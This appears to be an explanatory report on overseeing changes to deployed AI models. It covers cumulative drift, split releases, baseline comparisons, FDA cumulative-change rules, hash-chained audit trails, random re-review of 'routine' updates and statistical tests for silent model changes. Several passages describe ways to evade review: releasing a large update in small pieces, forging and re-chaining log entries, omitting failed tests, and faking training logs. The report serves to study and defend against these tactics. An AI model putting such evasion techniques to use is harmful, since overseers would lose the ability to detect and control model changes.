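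For now, an overseer can use internal comparisons to decide which behaviour to test. A new feature or a shifted attribution may have no effect on users. If a comparison suggested that the hospital's sorter had become less sensitive to dizziness, the committee could write 200 messages about dizziness, run both versions on them and ask doctors to judge the results. If the doctors found that the new version missed urgent cases, the committee could reject the update without having to trust the comparison tool.

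## Small updates that add up to a large change

An overseer who checks each update separately can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose each update is allowed to change at most 5% of a system's decisions, and a developer releases ten updates that each change 2%. If each update changes different decisions, the latest version differs from the original on 20% of decisions.

Ten updates that each change 2% of a model's yes-or-no decisions usually change less than 20% in total. If each update flipped a random 2%, some decisions would flip back, and the total would be about 17%. Real updates also tend to change the same borderline decisions. Of the changes that Usama and Qadir's medical and legal updates made outside their declared scopes, 74–85% also appeared in at least two other fine-tuned models. The total could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so the overseer has to measure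 it.

### Gradual drift and deliberate splitting

Sometimes a large change builds up without anyone planning it. The invented hospital's vendor retrains the message sorter every quarter on the nurses' recent decisions. Suppose that after one update, the sorter marks slightly fewer dizziness messages as urgent. The nurses get used to handling the rest in the "same day" pile, and the vendor then retrains the sorter on those decisions. If the share marked urgent fell by 4 percentage points with each update, it would drop from 96% to 56% in ten updates, or two and a half years.

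*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can have innocent causes, for example when a manufacturer simplifies a model to use fewer inputs. In one simulation, each proposed model was worse by half the permitted margin on one measure and better by a quarter of the margin on another. With a margin of 4 percentage points, the share of sick patients detected might fall by 2 points while the share of healthy patients correctly cleared rose by 1 point. Even if the measure that got worse alternated with each update, both would be 5 points lower after ten updates. An approval rule that compared each model only with the most recently approved one consistently failed to prevent the decline.

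In deliberate splitting, a developer plans a large change and releases it in pieces small enough to pass as routine. This can be technically easy, because a developer can apply a LoRA update's added weights at reduced strength. Usama and Qadir's policy update, applied at a quarter of its strength, still raised the share of science and technology articles filed under "Business" by 36–45 percentage points, about half its full effect. A developer could release the weaker version first and increase the strength over the next three releases. There seems to be no public case of an AI company doing this to avoid review.

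Comparing each version with the previous one misses both drift and splitting, because the baseline moves with every update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures how often two consecutive versions handle the same request differently, for example when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. This helps staff find requests to inspect, but the count restarts with each release. *RADE* also recommends a persistent set of regression tests, which could catch some accumulated drift if the pass marks stayed fixed.

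The labelled test from Balachandran has a similar limit. It can split one error allowance across all the updates in a sequence, which controls the risk of ever issuing a false certificate. But a correct certificate with a tolerance of 1 point allows accuracy to fall by almost 1 point, so ten correct certificates allow a fall of almost 10 points.

### Comparing every update with the baseline

The main remedy is to compare each update with the baseline version and apply the limit to the total change. In the ten-update example, the total could reach 6% at the third update, and the overseer would then ask for a review. Comparing each update with the previous version still helps show which update introduced a change. The FDA recommends both comparisons for devices with a change plan.

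*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents that revise their own prompts, memories and tools. An update must improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect, and no protected capability may fall more than a set margin below its level in a fixed reference version. With a margin of 3 percentage points, a capability that started at 90% should stay at or above 87% however many updates the agent makes.

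Replacing the reference version can bring the drift back, because the next 3-point drop is then measured from a lower starting point. Lonkar therefore requires a "bridge" test between the old reference and the new one, and adds up the losses permitted at each replacement. The paper supports the rule with proofs and a simulation, but does not test it on a real agent.

In the bio-creep study, two stricter approval rules controlled the decline by requiring each new model to be acceptable when compared with every model approved before it. This also protects improvements. If a device started at 90%, rose to 95% and then fell back to 90%, a comparison with the baseline would show no loss, but a comparison with the better version would. These rules require more testing, since the tenth update needs ten comparisons.

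Any of these comparisons requires a working copy of the old version. Storing the weights is relatively easy, but the operator also needs the old system prompt, filters, retrieved documents and tools, and software and hardware that can still run them. The operator must also keep the tests, including any model that grades the answers. Lonkar warns that an update can change an agent's style in ways that affect how well an automated grader agrees with the reference method, and asks for the grader to be rechecked with every update.

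A customer of a hosted model may not be able to keep the baseline model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, points out that a provider can shut down a model, replace it or redirect requests to a successor. The customer could save the old model's answers to a fixed set of inputs, but couldn't find out how it would have answered new ones.

The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as the baseline ages. After two years, the hospital's original sorter would not recognise many new drug names, and the current version should sort messages containing them differently. Someone has to separate these intended differences from the rest, which is a good reason to do a new full review periodically and adopt a new baseline.

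### The FDA's rule on cumulative changes

US medical device guidance included a baseline comparison long before the current change plans. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not specific to AI, a manufacturer can make many minor changes without a new submission. But each time, it should compare the changed device with the "original device", usually the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). If the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should make a new submission, even if the latest change is trivial. Otherwise it must document the change.

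Suppose the alarm software from the FDA's example detected 90% of real episodes when the agency cleared it, and each of four later updates lowered that rate by 1 percentage point. The manufacturer would have to judge whether the total fall from 90% to 86% was significant, not just the latest fall from 87% to 86%. The FDA doesn't say how large a fall must be to count as significant, so the manufacturer still has some discretion.

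The FDA treats a software change as a design change even if it is called a "bug fix", "patch" or "tweak". Manufacturers should assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and consider software changes alongside other changes to the device. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) applies the same cumulative rule to changes that do not involve software.

When a manufacturer makes a new submission, the FDA asks it to also describe earlier changes to details that the first submission would have covered. Reviewers can then see a series of changes that the manufacturer had judged too small to report. Before a new submission, the evidence of these changes stays in the manufacturer's files, which an FDA investigator can request.

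Each clearance also creates a new baseline. If the agency cleared the alarm software again at 86%, the manufacturer would measure the next decline from there. Small declines could therefore continue across several clearances unless reviewers also looked at the older versions, as in Lonkar's bridge test. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying duty to report significant changes is.

### Adding up the leaks

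Usama and Qadir show how to limit the total change by adding up the certificates for individual updates. For each update, let *ℓ* be the share of all traffic that lies outside the declared scope and gets a different decision. If the scope covers 20% of traffic and the update leaks on 2% of the rest, *ℓ* is 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6%. After *T* updates, the share of traffic that lies outside every declared scope and gets a different decision from the original version is at most

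*ℓ*<sub>1</sub> + *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ℓ*<sub>*T*</sub>.

If the original and latest versions decide differently on an input, at least one update must have changed the decision. If the input lies outside every update's scope, that change was a leak, so the sum includes it. The sum therefore cannot be too low, though it can be too high because it also counts decisions that changed and later changed back.

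An operator does not know the exact leaks, so it has to add up the certified upper bounds, each of which could be wrong. To keep the overall risk at 5%, Usama and Qadir give update number *t* a risk of 5% × 6/(π²*t*²). This is about 3% for the first update, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth, and the risks never add up to more than 5%. The extra testing is modest. If the tenth update changed nothing outside its scope, the operator would need 728 inputs to certify it at 2%, compared with 451 for a single update that could use the whole 5%.

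The audit traffic must also be independent of the models. An operator can use the same audit inputs for several updates only if nobody used the results to train a model or choose which one to release. That is hard to arrange because companies usually audit an update to decide whether to release it. The simplest solution is to collect fresh traffic each time. Otherwise the operator must use a much stricter error level. With four candidates for each update, the operator would have to divide the error level for the tenth update by 4<sup>10</sup>, more than a million.

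Usama and Qadir tested the bound by applying medical, legal, policy and fact-editing updates, each starting from the result of the previous one. They compared ordinary training with anchoring, which penalises changes on ordinary traffic.

| Measured outside all four scopes | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift after four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Drift after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
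| Upper bound for the anchored updates, from adding certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Upper bound for the anchored updates, from certifying the total drift directly | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The bound held for both models, but it was about three times the actual drift. Directly certifying the difference from the original gave a much better estimate, so an operator that still has the original should do that instead. Adding up certificates is most useful when the original is gone.

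Without anchoring, drift depended heavily on the order of the updates. In a second order on Qwen, drift peaked at 56.3% with ordinary updates and never exceeded 4.1% with anchored ones. However, anchoring weakened the fact-editing update. The researchers used one audit set throughout, which was valid because they had not used it to train or select any model in the sequence. They did not repeat the sequences on their held-out questions.

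The bound also becomes useless after enough updates. Twenty certificates of 5% add up to 100%, and a developer with weekly releases would reach that total in about five months. And the calculation assumes that the mix of traffic stays the same, but the messages a hospital receives may change considerably over several years.

### Many narrow scopes

The bound does not cover inputs inside a declared scope, so it applies to less traffic as scopes accumulate. After four updates in the experiment, the declared scopes together covered about 41% of traffic. Ten non-overlapping scopes of 8% each would exclude 80%, although each would look narrow on its own.

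The lifetime bound covers only inputs that no update has included in its scope. If a developer declares medical questions as the scope of one update and a later legal update changes medical answers, those changes count as leakage in the legal update's certificate but not towards the lifetime total. A developer could also split a large change into pieces, declare a different small scope for each, and pass every leakage test.

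An overseer could keep a running total of the share of traffic that all the scopes cover, and require a full review when it passes, say, 25%. Inside the scopes, the overseer would still need to check whether the latest version gives worse results than the baseline.

### Treating several updates as one

US courts can counter deliberate splitting in tax cases with the step-transaction doctrine, which lets them treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. In a passage quoted by The Tax Adviser, the Tax Court describes a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may disregard those stops. The comparison with AI updates is only an analogy, since nobody seems to have proposed applying the doctrine to them.

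Vasquez (2008), in a memorandum for the Internal Revenue Service, sets out three tests, any one of which is enough, and applies them to a group of companies that bought goods at full list price. They later got back the difference between that price and a discounted price their parent had negotiated. Vasquez concludes that the companies had really bought the goods at the lower price and could not deduct the higher one as a cost.

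| Test | What it requires in tax law | Possible evidence for model updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End result | The parties intended the steps from the outset to reach one result | A release plan, or a finished model, that is older than the first update |
| Interdependence | The early steps would have been pointless without the later ones | Tests showing that an early update has little use alone, and engineers' reasons for releasing it |
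| Binding commitment | The parties were already bound to take the later steps when they took the first | A contract that promises a customer the final behaviour by a certain date |

The end-result test would suit a case in which a developer released one large update at gradually increasing strength. If investigators found the full set of added weights in a file created before the first release, the developer could hardly argue that it had planned each step separately. To test for interdependence, investigators could run each update without the later ones and see whether it did anything useful. The result would be suggestive at best, because companies sometimes release groundwork for unfinished features.

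The binding-commitment test would rarely help, since a software company can usually cancel a planned release. Courts seldom use it in tax cases, according to The Tax Adviser. *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a case summary on MSSU's university website, describes a buyer whose options on three parcels of land depended on funding from Congress. The court refused to combine the sales, partly because the buyer had no obligation to acquire all three. A developer could similarly argue that it was free to stop after any update.

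Gradual drift would probably fail all three tests, because nobody planned the result. An overseer can catch drift without evidence of a plan, by comparing the latest version with the baseline, but such evidence would let the overseer act sooner. An overseer who learned at the first of four releases that the developer had already built the final version could demand a review of the whole change before users received the other three.

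## Audit trails for model changes

An investigator who suspects that a developer split or mislabelled an update needs to know what people planned, tested and decided at the time. Companies often have this information but keep it in several places. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out which version gave the advice and who approved it, the bank has to search experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and emails. An audit trail puts these records in one chronological sequence and makes later alterations detectable.

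### What a reviewer needs

To test a change label months later, a reviewer has to repeat the comparison between versions and reconstruct the decision. The trail therefore needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The request and its stated reason | Compare the purpose with what the engineers built |
| Versions of the data, code, prompts and settings | See what changed |
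| Hashes of the old and new models | Confirm that the stored files are the ones staff tested and released |
| Evaluation results, including failures | See what the developer knew before release, and repeat the tests |
| The classification, its author and the reasons | Check the label against the written criteria |
| Approvals and waivers | See who agreed to which version, and on what conditions |
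| Release date and any rollback | Connect a complaint with the version in use |

The organisation must keep the model files as well as their hashes. It should also keep every label given to an update, because a record of only the final label would not show that someone had changed their mind.

Evaluation entries are more useful if software can check them. For each update, Balachandran's labelled test records the tolerance, the confidence level, the verdict, the number of labels used, where testing stopped and the result for each subgroup. A reviewer could see, for example, that the vendor had passed an update with a tolerance of 5 points when its own procedure allowed only 1.

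### Linking technical events to decisions

Ojewale and colleagues divide their proposed audit trail into capture, store and use layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the engineers' existing tools write an entry whenever training starts, an evaluation finishes or a setting changes. People add entries for approvals, for attestations (such as a statement that testing was complete) and for risk waivers, which allow a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. Each entry added by a person records who is responsible, the reason, any conditions and the supporting documents.

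Every entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment involved. A reviewer can search for one model, see its training data, test results, approvals and releases on a single timeline, and check whether the approval came before the release and covered the same version. Experiment trackers usually don't record approvals.

If a vendor refuses to show customers its raw logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model's hash. The hypothetical hospital could then link its own approval to the vendor's training record without seeing other hospitals' messages.

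The researchers also built a small open-source Python library. It records events from a widely used training tool and from a web server that runs the model, and gives compliance staff commands for entering their decisions. They demonstrated it with example components, not in a working organisation. They call for field experiments to test whether audit trails change how people behave.

### How hash chaining exposes an altered entry

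The library uses hash chaining to make alterations detectable. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry breaks its link with the next.

Suppose that, in a dishonest version of the hospital example, the vendor tested the new sorter on 100 messages about dangerous symptoms. Its log might contain these entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

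| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 April: request to retrain on the winter's messages | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 April: symptom test failed, 58 of 100 marked urgent | 7c1e | b92a |
| 3 | 10 April: update classified as routine and approved | b92a | 4f08 |

Suppose somebody later edits entry 2 to read "passed, 96 of 100". A reviewer who recalculates its hash gets e3d5 instead of b92a. If the forger also replaces the stored hash with e3d5, entry 3 still lists b92a as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer match.

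The forger can get around this by recalculating entry 3 as well, which changes its hash from 4f08 to, say, 91c7. The chain is then consistent again, so a program that checks only the log will accept it. To prevent this, the vendor has to give the latest hash to somebody else. If the hospital had received 4f08 on 10 April, it would notice that the log now ends in 91c7. It would also notice if entry 3 had been deleted. The chain alone would not reveal the deletion, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

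Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services and a ledger run by a neutral party as ways to make an audit trail harder to forge. They also suggest that each person or organisation sign their own entries, so that a forger would need the signing keys too.

### Legal duties to keep records

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, providers must build high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system's operation and identify situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification. Most of these requirements concern how the system runs. The reference to substantial modification comes closest to covering updates, but appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. Balachandran reads Article 12 as requiring traceable evidence of system changes,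 a reading that goes further than the article's wording.

The Act's documentation duties cover changes to the model more directly. Under Annex IV, a provider's technical documentation must describe the relevant changes made during the system's life and include dated, signed test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, but generally has to keep automatic logs for only six months. A provider that updates every quarter could therefore lawfully delete the operating logs of its baseline version before anyone asked to compare them with later ones. The provider also judges which changes are "relevant", and Annex IV does not expressly require it to record who classified a change or why.

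In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" describing a system's purpose, data, testing and monitoring. An agency would have to update the Dossier after a material model change. Its change log would record whether the agency had retrained the model, changed its data sources or altered its pre- or post-processing, and why. The Dossier would also name the officials who can authorise changes. A Dossier for the ICE detention tool would have shown who authorised the removal of the "release" recommendation.

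The change log records changes to the model, while the Dossier's monitoring plan covers how the model operates. The Dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people affected by a decision could challenge its gaps in court. If a vendor claimed trade secrecy, the agency would have to explain what was missing. Caputo's list of contents does not include tamper evidence, so an agency would need something like a hash chain to show that it had not edited the log before a lawsuit.

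### What signatures and training records can prove

A developer can sign a model cryptographically, which lets anyone check who published the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show how the publisher made the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this problem for quantization, a change that many companies would call routine. A developer may sign the original weights, but somebody else often makes the lower-precision copy that people run. That person could add a hidden behaviour to the copy and still give it a valid signature.

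A reviewer can confirm that an update labelled "quantization" did nothing else to the weights by repeating the conversion and getting an identical file, but only if the company logged every setting. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on the website Hugging Face, and none recorded the full software environment. In a trial with four collections, the researchers could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried first from the published information alone. When they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, missing details of the conversion, 7 of 8 files matched exactly on one type of processor.

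Training is harder to repeat because it takes far more computation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that lists the documents used in each training step and commits the developer to the resulting weights. An auditor can check that the hash chain is intact, that the documents match the declared dataset, that the first and last entries match the real models, and that the recorded results are consistent. Even if all these checks pass, the developer could have produced the weights in some other way. Rerunning parts of the training gives stronger evidence, but *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have made false logs that pass one well-known check of this kind and take less computation to produce than honest training.

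*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes forgery harder by having the company training the model seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then restores a saved copy of the full training state, reruns the selected steps and compares the results exactly. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the system rejected records that skipped training steps or misreported the model's error or how far its weights had moved. It does not detect harmful data that the company openly declared, so the hospital's vendor would pass, because it did train on the nurses' decisions.

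An auditor may only want to know whether particular data went into a model. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a signed record that shows this. In a test on a model with about 2 billion weights, producing the record made training take at most 1.19 times as long. With this record, the hospital could check whether the vendor had trained on the messages from that crowded winter. The fast version relies on a disguised program that the researchers assume the trainer cannot forge or modify.

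Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model so that anyone can rerun any training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. Many volunteers could check the whole run by dividing the steps among themselves. Training was about five times slower than with standard software, although this would matter less for a short fine-tuning run. The researchers say their method can expose undisclosed training data but does not remove bias from a model.

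These reruns require access to data and weights that a company may want to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs let it prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a particular model produced an output, that the developer carried out each training step on the declared data, or that the training had a certain property, such as yielding a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves such scores for language models, and the computation this takes does not grow with the length of the training.

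A vendor could in principle use such a proof to show how well an update performed on the hospital's own test messages, but the score would not establish how the vendor had trained the model. *OVIG* (2026) makes the same point about all checks of final behaviour, and adds that proofs of the training itself remain resource-intensive for large models. An auditor also cannot easily determine a model's goals from its training records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that verifying which goals a developer trained a model to follow is an open problem.

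### Checking the hospital's "routine refresh"

Suppose the hospital's committee obtains the vendor's full audit trail for the original, honest version of the refresh. The request lists new drug names and new clinics as the reason for the update. But the entry on training data shows that the vendor retrained the sorter on all of the winter's messages, using the nurses' decisions as the correct answers. Nine-tenths of those messages mention neither new drugs nor new clinics, so the update reached well beyond its stated purpose.

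The committee would find another mismatch in the evaluation entry. The vendor recorded no separate result for dangerous symptoms, and the nurses supplied the correct answers for the test too. If doctors had supplied the answers for the first review, the new accuracy figure would not measure what the committee had relied on.

These mismatches give the committee a reason to doubt the label, but it still has to compare how the two models behave, using the hashes to confirm that it is testing the right versions. Even if the new version missed urgent cases that the old one caught, the evidence would still be consistent with an honest mistake.

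Other entries could help show motive. An engineer might have first written "match the nurses' current practice" as the reason for the update, then changed it to "refresh vocabulary" a day before the committee met. This edit would suggest that somebody knew the update did more than add new words, although people also edit requests to make them clearer. A reviewer would want to know who made the edit and whether that person had seen the test results.

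A missing approver can also be suspicious. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires its clinical safety lead to approve any change to the source of the correct answers. If she was on leave and her named deputy signed, the audit trail should record that. It would be much more suspicious if a manager reassigned the approval to someone else after she asked for a symptom test.

Reclassification after a failed test would be the strongest of these signs. In the dishonest version, the sorter failed the symptom test on 9 April, and the vendor approved it as routine the next day. If its label had been "substantial" until then, and the model's hash was the same on both days, the label had changed but the model had not. The vendor might say the test file was faulty, but the trail should then contain a corrected test and its result.

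Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. An investigator would still need to interview the people involved and look at other updates. A single relabelling after a failed test might have an innocent explanation, but such an explanation is less likely if the same manager has done it six times.

### False and missing entries

Hash chaining can show that nobody has altered an entry since it was written, but the entry may have been false from the start. If an engineer types "passed" for a test that failed, the chain preserves the false result. Falsifying a result is harder when the testing software writes the entry, though an engineer who controls the software could still change what it reports. The best check is to rerun the test on the stored model.

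Omissions are harder to find because an entry that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. A developer could test five candidate updates privately and log only the best one, and the log would still look complete. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt likewise bypassed the review that would normally have created a record.

An organisation can prevent some omissions by making release depend on the log. Ojewale and colleagues' format allows a rule that an approval entry must come before any deployment entry. But deploying an update without logging it would not trigger that rule, so the system that runs the models also has to block any version without an approval.

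Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate of this kind in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. Before a model enters a trusted environment, software checks its signature and the recorded evidence about its data, code, settings and tests. The gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it until someone supplies the missing evidence. The paper presents a position and a plan for testing the gate, but no results yet. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot rule out subtle hidden behaviour.

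The gate would need to cover system prompts and filters as well as weights, or staff could still change a system's behaviour without leaving a record. Even then, it can ensure only that a released version has the required entries, so someone could still run a test on another computer and not disclose that it failed.

### Who keeps the log

If one team labels a model change, tests it and administers the log, it can write false entries and leave out inconvenient ones. People under investigation may also destroy records. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to charges including obstruction of justice, because employees had deleted documents about the emissions software when they expected an order to preserve them.

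Separating these duties means that several people have to cooperate in order to hide something. The engineer who requests an update should not classify or approve it, and neither the engineer nor the approver should be able to edit the log. An outside body, such as the customer or a regulator, can hold copies of the latest hashes at almost no cost. The hashes do not reveal the contents of the log, so the developer has little reason to object. (Publishing a hash for each public version would also help outsiders identify it.)

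Some of this separation can be built into hardware. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a protected part of the processor to isolate the training program. Software records the hashes of the data and models that go in and come out, signs the record with a key from the protected hardware, and sends it to an append-only log. This added less than 8% to training time in the researchers' tests. The design assumes that the log's operator is honest, but the researchers expect model vendors to run some of the logs themselves, so an overseer should prefer an independent operator.

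### Re-reviewing routine updates at random

Independent custody protects entries once they reach the log, but an entry's label may still be wrong. To look for wrong labels, an overseer can have a separate team reclassify a random sample of "routine" updates from the stored evidence. The overseer should choose the sample only after the developer has sealed the labels and test results, as Xia and colleagues do for training steps, so that nobody knows in advance which records will be checked.

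The formula for checking training steps also works for updates. If a company labels 200 updates as routine in a year and the overseer re-reviews 10 of them at random, a single mislabelled update has a 5% chance of being chosen. The chance of choosing at least one is about 23% if five updates are mislabelled and 41% if ten are. For a 90% chance with ten mislabelled updates, the overseer would have to re-review about 40. A small random sample is useful against a habit of mislabelling but will probably miss an isolated case. These figures assume that re-reviewing a mislabelled update always reveals the wrong label.

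Concentrating on suspicious updates can shorten re-review, but it can also lengthen it. In experiments with training records, Xia and colleagues checked steps with unusual measurements more often than the rest. This suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps with altered learning rates, but only 1 of the 15 skipped steps. The method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate settings, compared with purely random checks that had the same 90% target for selecting an altered step. It took 38% longer than random checks when all the skipped steps fell outside the suspicious group. An overseer might similarly re-review more of the updates that changed many decisions, while still drawing part of the sample from all routine updates.

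Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that independent assignment and random rechecks can make reports more honest. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied audits of industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the results do not show how much the rechecks contributed. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on the labels that companies give to AI updates.

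## What outsiders can detect and verify

A team that re-reviews "routine" updates needs the developer's stored models and records. Most customers and researchers have neither, and a regulator may not have them until it opens an investigation. These outsiders have only the developer's public documents and API. With these, they can try to find out whether the system they use is the one the developer evaluated, and whether it has changed since they last tested it.

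### Names that stay the same while models change

Customers choose a model by putting its name in each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. An alias lets customers get improvements without editing their software, but they may end up using a different version from the one they tested.

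DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found from the company's release notes that the model behind this alias changed in ten releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek publicly linked each change to a named version and a date, so the changes do not meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of silent updates. But customers who did not read the notes would have seen the same name throughout.

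Companies promise more for named snapshots, but usually not that everything around the model will stay the same. Of the six companies whose public documents *Auditing a Moving Target* reviews, Anthropic makes the firmest promise of fixed versions, but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI tells customers that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

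The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure, for example, by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also quantize a model's weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision. Of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision it used for each model.

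### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, measures how much companies disclose about changes made to models after release. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Fireworks AI, Google Vertex AI, Groq, Replicate and Together AI). The 29 main questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety reports. Four separate questions apply only to hosts.

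One person scored all the companies, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source and exact passage behind each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

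The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The answers to individual questions are more informative than these totals:

| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can use to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
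| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Most of these companies therefore publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders cannot connect this material to the system in use. Doing so would require a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the version the company evaluated to the version it serves.

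OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the better-documented models in the sample. The company's safety report gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", and API customers can call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not specify which snapshot produced the results. If a researcher found that "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refused fewer dangerous requests than the report suggests, OpenAI might have changed the model, or it might have tested a different version.

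Anthropic comes closest to a complete chain of evidence linking the model it evaluated to the one customers use. It gives its recent models fixed names and states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but customers who test the public version should not expect the same figures. They also have to take Anthropic's word that the API runs the evaluated snapshot with the same system prompt and filters.

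A company can keep careful internal records and publish none of them, so a low score on the scorecard is not evidence of hidden updates. Meta's API was also partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check.

### Hashes and protected hardware

The model host Replicate already partly links test results to the model customers use. It identifies every version of a model by a content hash calculated from the model's files, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can publish the hash with the test results, and a customer can later request exactly that version. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other companies could do the same if they chose to.

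That argument is convincing about naming versions but weaker about verifying them. A customer who receives only answers cannot calculate the hash of the model that produced them, so must still trust Replicate to run the version it names.

Hardware could reduce the need for this trust. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines trusted execution environments, the kind of protected hardware that *Atlas* uses during training. The hardware can issue a signed statement about the program and model it is running. A customer could compare the hash in that statement with the one the evaluator published. In a test with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia chip, the protection reduced tokens processed per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

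The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider would also have to agree to the arrangement and, as with a release gate, include the system prompt and filters in the signed statement.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Developers' terms of service may bar outsiders from testing a model themselves. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in this way. Only Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on the scorecard, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. The other five (Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products.

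Counting all six may overstate the problem, since a university researcher who publishes a safety test is not obviously building a competitor. But the wording is broad enough to make a cautious lawyer hesitate. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports described benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". A regulator may be able to override such terms, but a customer that ignores them could lose a service it depends on.

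### Comparing two samples of answers

An outsider who cannot verify a model's version can still test whether the model has changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, and the tester has to compare many answers rather than two.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem, in which one asks whether two samples could have come from the same source. Their test works as follows:

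1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiment, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The tester collects an average of 10 reference answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They can come from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date.
3. The tester collects the same number of answers from the API under suspicion, with the same settings.
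4. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
5. The program uses these counts to calculate a distance between the two samples, and checks whether chance could explain it.

The distance is *A* + *B* − 2*C*, where *A* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *B* is the average between two answers from the API, and *C* is the average between one answer from each sample. If both samples come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. For example, if *A* and *B* are both 12 and *C* is 11, the distance is 2.

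To check whether a distance of 2 is unusually large, the program can shuffle the answers between the two samples and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 2 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ. This threshold gives a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model.

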